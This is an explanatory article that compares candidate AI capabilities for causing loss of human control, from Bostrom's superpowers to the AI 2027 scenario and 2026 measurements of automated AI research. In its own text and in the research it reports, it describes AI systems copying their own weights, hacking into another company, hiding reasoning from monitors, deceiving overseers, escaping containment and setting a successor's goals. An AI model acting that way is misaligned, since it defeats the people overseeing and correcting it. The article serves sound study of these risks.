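# Which AI capability would first make loss of control possible: the rival candidates compared

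## What a decisive capability is and where the list of candidates comes from

In AI safety research, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people either cannot regain control or can do so only by making extreme sacrifices. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this concern in the early decades of computing, long before any machine gave practical cause for it. Researchers today disagree about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

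People who take the risk seriously also disagree about which ability would make loss of control possible first. Five candidates come up repeatedly: automated AI research (AI systems doing the work of AI researchers with little or no human help), offensive cyber ability (skill at breaking into computers), superhuman persuasion, weapons design, and robotics combined with an economy that could run without people. Some researchers think that no single ability would be decisive.

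A decisive capability is the first ability that would let an AI system bring about loss of control, given everything else in place at the time. A company that expects this ability to be hacking will run different tests from one that expects it to be AI systems improving their successors, and a government will pay for different defences depending on which it expects.

### What counts as losing control

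The definition of loss of control given here comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report distinguishes an active form, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, from a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their own control erodes. Its chapter on the subject deals with the active form. Most of the argument about decisive capabilities does too, because passive loss does not require AI systems to defeat anyone, only to be good enough that people stop checking them. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors, includes both forms in one definition.

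The safety report lists three conditions for active loss of control. An AI system must have capabilities that could undermine human control. It must have a propensity to use them that way, either because someone directs it to or because it is misaligned, meaning disposed to act against the intentions of developers, users or society. And people must have deployed it in an environment that gives it the opportunity, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI agent with access to cloud computing could start new machines or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server, which a customer service chatbot could not do.

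The search for a decisive capability concerns the capability condition, but the other two conditions still matter. For example, an AI system needs less hacking skill if its operators have already given it more access.

Which capability is decisive also depends on how strictly one defines loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus. Some definitions require an AI more intelligent than humans, and others only a "sufficiently capable" one. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible, while the definitions in the safety report and the Singapore Consensus both include having no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues therefore propose three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm and is relatively easy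 to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, and perhaps costly, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. A modest capability might be decisive for a bounded loss but far from enough for a strict one, so two researchers who name different candidates may have different outcomes in mind.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

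Most current lists of candidates resemble one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014, in his book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asked which skills would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world, and named six "cognitive superpowers". Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, pairs each of them with its use:

- Intelligence amplification, which includes AI programming, lets the system raise its own intelligence.
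- Strategizing lets it reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
- Social manipulation helps it escape human control, win support and get people to do what it wants.
- Hacking gives it stolen hardware, money and infrastructure, and another way out of confinement.
- Technology research supplies military force, surveillance and space transport.
- Economic productivity earns money to spend on the takeover.

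Bostrom counts an AI system's skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. A system that hacks better than the best human hacker would not qualify if the world's security teams, with their own tools, could still hold it off. Most tests compare AI systems with individual experts, so the "superhuman" performance reported in headlines usually falls well below what Bostrom meant by a superpower.

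His takeover scenario has four stages. In the first, pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. In the second, recursive self-improvement, the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement. This causes an intelligence explosion, in which better systems build better systems at an accelerating rate, and the AI may develop any superpowers it still lacks. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative, and escapes human control if it needs to. In the fourth, overt implementation, it carries out the plan, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

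Skill at AI research comes first and yields the rest, so it is an enabling capability, meaning one that matters mainly because it produces others. The AI uses hacking and manipulation in the covert stage, and new technology mostly in the overt one. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), a paper on keeping an AI system confined, describes how the six superpowers might help an AI escape. Strategy and hacking together might let it out through a security flaw. Strong technology research might uncover surprising side channels, which are unintended physical or technical routes by which information leaks. Social manipulation might sway the people guarding it, and the remaining superpowers would let it make compelling offers or threats.

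The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the premise behind all this. Bostrom reasons that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals, so a large gain in machine intelligence would bring a large gain in power. Davis replied that a much larger increase in brain size came before humans appeared and brought no such power. He suggested that the machine might stand to people as an elephant stands to a mouse. This is a good objection to any argument from general intelligence to general power. It is weaker against a claim about a particular skill, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid, because one can examine how that skill leads to power.

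### Sotala's crucial capabilities

*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) moved the discussion towards particular skills. Sotala argued that an AI with only the abilities a takeover requires would be as dangerous as a superintelligent one. The usual argument is that an AI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would let it take over the world, but superintelligence matters in that argument only because it is assumed to include those abilities. An AI that has them might be mediocre at most other things, so people watching for superintelligence might miss it.

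Sotala calls these abilities crucial capabilities. He focuses on three that could do major damage (social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare) and expects there are others. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter the post is based on, he says they could appear anywhere on the path from narrow AI, built for a limited range of tasks, to full superintelligence.

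Two of Sotala's points affect how to rank the candidates. First, the level of skill that makes an AI dangerous depends on the circumstances. The better the world's vaccines and detection, the more capable an AI would have to be at biological attack to pose a major risk. Second, position can substitute for skill. Someone authorised to control a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. Similarly, an AI system that people had willingly put in control of a large corporation would not need hacking or persuasion to gain resources. Sotala lists several reasons people might hand over control, from competitive pressure to misplaced confidence in the system's values.

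Sotala also distinguishes two sizes of advantage. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other assets large enough to achieve complete world domination. Sotala adds the major strategic advantage, which may be too small for world domination but is large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophe here means serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths.

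Sotala argues that competition could lead an AI to act before it could win. If several AI systems exist and each could eventually achieve domination, waiting gives the others time to move first. A system might then attack despite poor odds because its odds would be worse later. In one of his scenarios, many weak and misaligned systems reason this way and cause catastrophic damage before people contain them. The distinction between a major advantage and one that allows domination affects the ranking because some abilities look far better suited to one than the other. Designing a pathogen could plausibly be enough to give an AI a major advantage, but domination would require the AI to keep its own hardware running afterwards, which a pathogen would not help it do.

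### The list that evaluators took up

Bostrom and Sotala were reasoning about systems that did not yet exist. By 2023 companies had general-purpose models to test, and *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) listed nine dangerous capabilities to test them for: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness, and self-proliferation. Its contributors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and policy institutes.

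Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances, including whether it is in training, under test or in real use. A model that can tell the difference can limit its good behavior to times when someone is checking. Self-proliferation covers breaking out of the local environment, earning money, using it to rent computers, and running more AI systems on them.

The list is still in use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, has a category for dangerous capabilities that includes eight of the nine, leaving out long-horizon planning.

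| Candidate | Bostrom | Sotala | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues, Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Intelligence amplification | Listed separately, as intelligence explosion | AI development | AI research and development |
| Offensive cyber ability | Hacking | Cyberwarfare | Cyber-offense | Conducting cyber attacks |
| Superhuman persuasion | Social manipulation | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion |
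| Weapons design | Technology research | Biological warfare | Weapons acquisition | None |
| Robotics and self-sufficiency | Economic productivity, intellectual work only | None | Self-proliferation, in part | Earning or seizing money and computing resources, in part |
| Other abilities | Strategizing | "Something else" | Deception, political strategy, long-horizon planning, situational awareness | Autonomous action and planning, oversight evasion |

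None of the four lists includes robots. Bostrom deliberately limits his list of superpowers to cognitive ones, and the one he calls economic productivity covers intellectual work. Physical self-sufficiency becomes a candidate only when we ask how an AI system would keep its power stations and chip factories running without human workers.

The lists have also shifted over the years from what an AI would need to conquer the world towards what it would need to escape oversight. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, tabulates seven capabilities relevant to loss of control: agentic capabilities (acting and planning autonomously), deception, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. Of these, only persuasion is among the five main candidates. Hacking appears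 in the report's text rather than its table, as one way an AI system could stop people from regaining control. Researchers who worry mainly about the moment of escape will rank the candidates differently from those who worry about the months after it, because escaping control and staying out of it are different problems.

Shevlane and colleagues did not rank their nine capabilities. They expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of them, and noted that an AI system can sometimes get a missing ability from its user, hired workers or other AI systems. As a rule of thumb, they treated a model as highly dangerous if its abilities together would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it was misaligned.

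### Four questions inside "which comes first"

Suppose that only one takeover route would work, and that it requires planning over months, hiding from monitors, and breaking into data centres. If AI systems acquire these abilities in that order, breaking into data centres is the decisive capability, because it completes the set. If the order were reversed, planning would be decisive, even though the abilities themselves would be the same.

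Another candidate is skill at AI research, which a system could use to acquire the other three capabilities. This skill isn't necessary for loss of control, since human developers might build the same capabilities by ordinary means, and it isn't immediately sufficient either. But it could determine when the other three arrive.

People who ask which capability comes first may be asking which one arrives earliest, which one every route to loss of control requires, which one would be enough given the state of the world, or which one produces the rest. Much of the literature answers only one of these questions. Bostrom's scenario is mainly about which capability produces the others, Sotala asks what would be enough, and the safety report describes what AI systems "would need", so a reader can agree with all three. A decisive capability is, by definition, the one that is enough given everything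 else in place, so any claim about it implicitly assumes what is already in place for both the AI system and its opponents.

### The first critical try

The answer also affects how much people can learn before the danger is real. Researchers often say that AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, must succeed on the "first critical try". In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) ties the phrase to decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. Any takeover attempt would fail before an AI system has that ability, but afterwards people are safe only if the system does not choose to try. The first critical try is the first time people's safety depends on that choice, and if alignment fails then, nobody will be in a position to correct it.

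Carlsmith thinks people sometimes make too much of the idea of a critical try. A sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could contain deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also get some very hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough in similar settings with lower stakes. He thinks the real difficulty is whether weaker AI systems resemble the dangerous one closely enough to learn from. They may not, particularly if AI systems work against attempts to discover their motives. Developers also may not know that the critical try is under way.

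How much people can learn from weaker systems before a dangerous one arrives plausibly depends on which capability is decisive. Weaker hacking systems leave break-ins that investigators can study, but people influenced by a weaker persuasive system may not think anything went wrong. Automated AI research could leave a wide gap between the last system people understood and the first dangerous one, because a single company might develop the systems in between in quick succession.

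Carlsmith adds that the advantage need not belong to one AI system. In his "unilateral" case, a single agent could take over without help from other AIs. In a "coordination" case, a group could do it together. In "correlation" cases, many agents seek power without agreeing to, over a short or long period, and people cannot correct them all in time. He thinks people can try to prevent the unilateral case by keeping the rest of the world strong relative to any one system. But the defence against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligent AI, and each AI added as a guard could also join a coalition.

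### Judgements of current ability

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. It added that experts "do not agree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities" would be needed. Agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, but lost track of longer ones. The length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In one laboratory study, a model copied files presented to it as its own weights to a new server. Models still could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud providers require, but this obstacle is too mundane to be very reassuring.

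The Singapore Consensus, dated July 2026, likewise states that evidence for every control-undermining capability on its list was growing but that current capabilities remained insufficient. It cites the safety report for this, so it is a second group's endorsement of the report's judgement rather than an independent finding.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades the quality of 19 studies on eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. It rates the overall case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use. The paper leans slightly against the claim that models have situational awareness, because it is hard to tell from the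 tests whether a model knows about itself or is repeating memorised text. The safety report, by contrast, describes leading models as starting to show situational awareness reliably. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, so the paper is a better guide to the state of the science than to the abilities of the newest models.

In the summer of 2026, an incident gave some reason to doubt these verdicts. AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, discusses the breach in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It presents the breach as a case in which a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together in a real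 system. The Panel defines loss of control more loosely than the safety report does, counting any case in which people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. People did stop the agents, so the episode falls well short of the strict degree of loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe. The Panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not take the successful halt as assurance about more capable agents.

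More recent evidence comes from inside the companies and is harder to weigh. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. She drew on more than two dozen sources, who said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or produced cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

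An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

The sources are anonymous and the article contains no test results, so outsiders cannot tell what "impossible to control" meant in a given test. When a model evades its monitors in a laboratory, that is evidence about its propensity and one group of capabilities, but it does not show whether the model could keep itself running against a determined effort to shut it down. Still, the article and the official assessments do not flatly contradict each other, because the safety report predates the models that alarmed the staff. Mills lists recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and the last two are candidates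 for the decisive capability.

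## Automated AI research

The case for ranking automated AI research first is that it could produce all the other candidate capabilities, as in Bostrom's takeover scenario. An automated researcher could build a successor that hacks, persuades or designs weapons far better than any existing system, even if the researcher had none of those skills.

This route also requires little from the outside world. AI research takes place on computers, so it needs no robots, and the system doing it does not have to persuade the public. It needs cooperation only from the company's own staff, who already want the work done. The company gives its research system computers, code and permission as part of the job, whereas a hacking system has to break into computers it isn't supposed to use.

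The argument is that AI systems can speed up AI research so much that each advance speeds up the next, and that the resulting systems would gain power over people. Nearly all the measurements from 2026 bear on the first claim, and there is much less evidence for the second.

### From automated coding to power in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of the whole route. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, roughly month by month, and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

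In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains agents to write software and uses them to speed up its own AI research. By March 2027, the company is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a model that programs better than the best human. Algorithmic progress speeds up only about fourfold, because coding is just one part of research and experiments still need computing power. By September, the next model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. Its copies make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, and the human staff can no longer follow what Agent-4 is doing.

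Agent-4 is also misaligned, and the company has asked it to help design its successor. Staff find evidence of the misalignment, and the scenario splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the company isolates Agent-4 and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which builds a superintelligent Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. Company and government leaders find Agent-5's advice so good that they let it run more and more of the economy and the armed forces. Agent-5 builds up an industrial base of robots, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

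Persuasion, robots and weapons all appear in this story, but only after automated research has produced a system that excels at them. People also hand over much of the power voluntarily. Arguably the most important step is when Agent-4 sets its successor's goals, because from then on every new ability belongs to a system that people do not control.

A detailed scenario can show that its steps fit together without showing that they are likely, and the whole sequence is less probable than any single step. Kokotajlo and colleagues present their scenario as one of many possible futures. Researchers have examined the acceleration in the middle of the scenario most closely.

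### The feedback model

When AI systems improve AI systems, each improvement gives the company more or better AI researchers, which speeds up the next improvement. But the easy ideas are found first, so the next improvement also takes more work.

The number r expresses the balance between them. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, where software efficiency means how much AI capability developers get from a fixed amount of computing power. If AI systems do all the research, each doubling of software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware, which doubles research effort per month. But cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Because the workforce has doubled, that work takes 2^(1/r)/2,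 or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the last doubling did.

The table shows the result if the first doubling takes 12 months. Its last row adds a limit on computing power, explained below.

| Value of r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 months | 21.7 months |
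| 1.2, with computing power fixed | 12 months | 15.1 months | 19.0 months |

If r is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last, leading to an intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing unless something else, such as more hardware, makes up the difference.

An r above 1 does not guarantee dramatic change soon. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling that takes twelve months, the first three doublings take 32 months. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, the model would imply infinitely many doublings within about nine years, which is impossible, so r must fall as software approaches its limits. The starting speed matters at least as much as r. If automation cut the first doubling to one month, the nine years would shrink to about nine months.

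Published estimates of r span both outcomes. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, at the research organisation Forethought, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6 in their 2025 analysis *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Historical data is hard to use to narrow the estimates much further. In the past, humans supplied the research labour and their computing power grew at the same time, so the data doesn't show what happens when labour grows alone.

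### Whether computing power for experiments is the bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and most tests involve training or running models. A company that suddenly had a million automated researchers would still have the same number of chips for their experiments. Probably the most important technical dispute about this candidate is whether the limited supply of chips would hold progress back.

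Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, assumes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally and can partly substitute for each other. In her simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power (a Cobb–Douglas function). A hundred times as much labour with the same chips therefore makes research ten times as fast.

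The last row of the table applies these weights to the feedback model. With computing power fixed, doubling the AI workforce raises effective research effort by only about 41 per cent, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2, rather than 1. With an r of 1.2, each doubling takes longer than the last. People who agree about how quickly ideas get harder to find could therefore still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

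An intelligence explosion would be harder to achieve if no amount of coding could replace other research work. Readers of an essay by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, discussed this case. If researchers originally spent half their time on other work, even instant coding could at most double their output. One reader said they could test many more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

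There are good replies to the bottleneck argument. More efficient software reduces the compute that many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments because they have better judgement about which ideas to test, a skill forecasters call research taste. An AI system with superhuman taste might learn as much from ten experiments as people learn from a hundred. But the value of some ideas only becomes clear at large scale, and testing them requires large training runs however good the researcher's judgement is.

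The companies' statements support parts of both positions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had generally estimated. But he also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. These statements are compatible because a company can train its final models with relatively little computing power after using a great deal of it on the experiments that made the training more efficient.

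OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how the company's researchers use agents, likewise describes computing power as a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents alone may not explain the increase.

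Nobody has yet seen what happens when AI research labour grows enormously while computing power stays the same. The 2026 evidence makes the strictest version of the bottleneck hard to believe, since progress at some companies appears to have sped up, but it does not rule out the milder, square-root version.

### Cotra's six milestones

"Automated AI research" can describe anything from agents that help with experiments to a laboratory with no people in it. Cotra divides this range into three stages by asking what would happen to output if the humans disappeared. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she applies them to any sector of the economy:

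- At adequacy, machines can just about produce something by themselves, though output falls catastrophically without people.
- At parity, removing the machines would slow the sector down more than removing the people.
- At supremacy, removing the people would increase output, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

Chess has reached supremacy, because a person paired with a chess computer can only do as well as the computer by always following its advice. Farming has not even reached adequacy, since tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could operate them. Losing the machines would also be a disaster, with yields probably falling by well over 90 per cent, but being that valuable does not make them able to farm without people.

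Cotra gets six milestones by applying the three stages to two sectors, AI research and AI production. AI production covers everything physical that AI depends on, including chip factories, the machines that equip them, and power stations.

She expects research to come first. She thought AI research was close to adequacy and would not have been entirely shocked if it had already got there, although her best guess was that a laboratory staffed only by agents would get stuck within weeks. Companies might not notice when they reach adequacy, because nobody would hand over a whole research programme to systems that could barely run it. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within a year of parity, because parity would give a company the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands.

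She puts production later partly because it demands a much wider range of skills, such as mining, electrical engineering and the control of robots. She also expects automated research to make those skills easier to acquire. The systems it produces might learn from far less data than current ones need, including data about physical work. Automating production would then mostly require building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

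This order supports the view that research skill is an enabling capability. It also separates the point when AI systems can improve themselves from the point when they no longer need people. Cotra thinks a takeover would be trivial for AI systems by production supremacy, when every country would depend on an automated military. Between research supremacy and production supremacy, AI systems might be brilliant at research but still rely on human workers to keep the electricity on. The milestones don't establish whether AI systems could take over during that period.

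### What companies measured in 2026

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In September, it said it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. But people still did most of the steering. Over the previous six months, they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

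The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlighted how uneven the results were: agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, compared with a little over $600 in mid-August.

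These are real tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so they are better evidence about research than a benchmark would be. But researchers choose tasks they think an agent might manage, and they choose different tasks as agents improve. A success rate of 46 per cent might understate progress if researchers were delegating harder work in October than in March. It might also overstate how much of the whole job agents could do, since nobody delegates the parts that look hopeless.

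In October, Google DeepMind reached a more cautious conclusion in the safety report for its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was writing most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

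A few weeks later the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. In an interview of 29 November, he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). He meant that AI systems were helping researchers design, tune and debug their successors, and he did not claim that the process ran by itself.

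The two statements can both be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its old pace. AI assistance would then be a major factor in progress without making it faster. The later statement also covers models released after Argon. Still, an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure to compare with the trend.

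The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, and only part of it is public. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

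Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check METR's judgement of it. METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

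Doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' own work. Cotra reasons that because training compute also drives progress, algorithmic progress would have to run two to three times as fast to double the total. In her model, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so this would take four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she estimates that labour would by now need to be sped up perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

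The match between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first figure depends heavily on the assumed weights and the second on people's impressions of their own productivity. If both are roughly right, the other inputs hold research back considerably, since a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace. The doubling does not establish whether r is above 1, because progress speeds up for a while whenever AI systems take over a growing share of the work, even if the feedback would later fade.

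Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the figures from OpenAI and Google undermine the more dramatic forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the figures with projections from METR's chart, which records how long a task AI systems can complete at a given success rate. By his reconstruction, the chart implies that the best models of September 2026 could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). The gaps narrow to 33 and 41 times when he compares the same models on both sides. He had already expressed scepticism about a fast takeoff in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

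Naam's comparison is a strong reason to doubt that companies are close to doing without human researchers, but a weaker one to doubt that research has sped up. An agent that fails often can still save a great deal of time if its user can spot the failures and try again. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, the company where the reported acceleration is largest, and he criticises it for publishing less than its rivals.

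Better tests might narrow the disagreement, but they are becoming harder to build. METR's next update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. By their definition, this is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

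They estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and extrapolate from that in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in software research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
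| Growth in the share of tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. Almost all of them rely on data from Anthropic, and an error in METR's estimate would shift several at once. The extrapolations from staff reports and task shares also leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates would be too late if the trends they start from are right. A small model by Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that software can drive an intelligence explosion without more hardware, which is the point at issue in the dispute over r and computing power.

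The group's earlier forecasts also deserve some weight. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is an easier milestone, reached when a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, METR estimated a speed-up so large that even the group's most aggressive model had given it less than a 4 per cent chance.

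When a measurement exceeds a model's forecast by this much, either the model was badly wrong or the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues mostly conclude that the model was wrong. Given how wide METR's range is, a more sceptical reader could reasonably attribute the gap partly to each. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI takeover, does something like this in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline.

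### Does research skill give an AI system any power?

If all of this happens, a company will have an AI that is the best AI researcher in the world, but it will still run in a data centre that people own. Being able to train better models doesn't by itself let it move money, command soldiers or stop someone from cutting off its electricity. To gain power, it has to hack, persuade or deceive someone, or build a successor that can. By this argument, the decisive capability is whichever of those skills is the last one the AI needs to gain power.

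An event at OpenAI supports the objection, because it suggests that an ability automated research was supposed to unlock may arrive before automated research does. On 7 August 2026, the company tightened security on its Astra model after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities, as defined in its safety framework. This was about 19 months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. AI agents had already been helping with research and may have contributed, but people were still directing the work.

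People who rank research first usually reply that the lag between research skill and the other abilities could be very short. Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they see a substantial chance that AI that beats experts at nearly everything will arrive the same year. If both do, they would be months apart at most, and it would make little practical difference which ability was the last one needed for loss of control. A government could not replace the vulnerable software in its power grid in that time, so any defence against the later abilities would have to be in place already.

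Even if software advances soon after AI research is automated, physical effects may take longer. Mowshowitz distinguishes the moment when AI takes over AI research from its first physical impact and from the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. He considers it possible but unlikely that the point of no return will come in 2027. Cotra's milestones also leave time between automating research and automating production.

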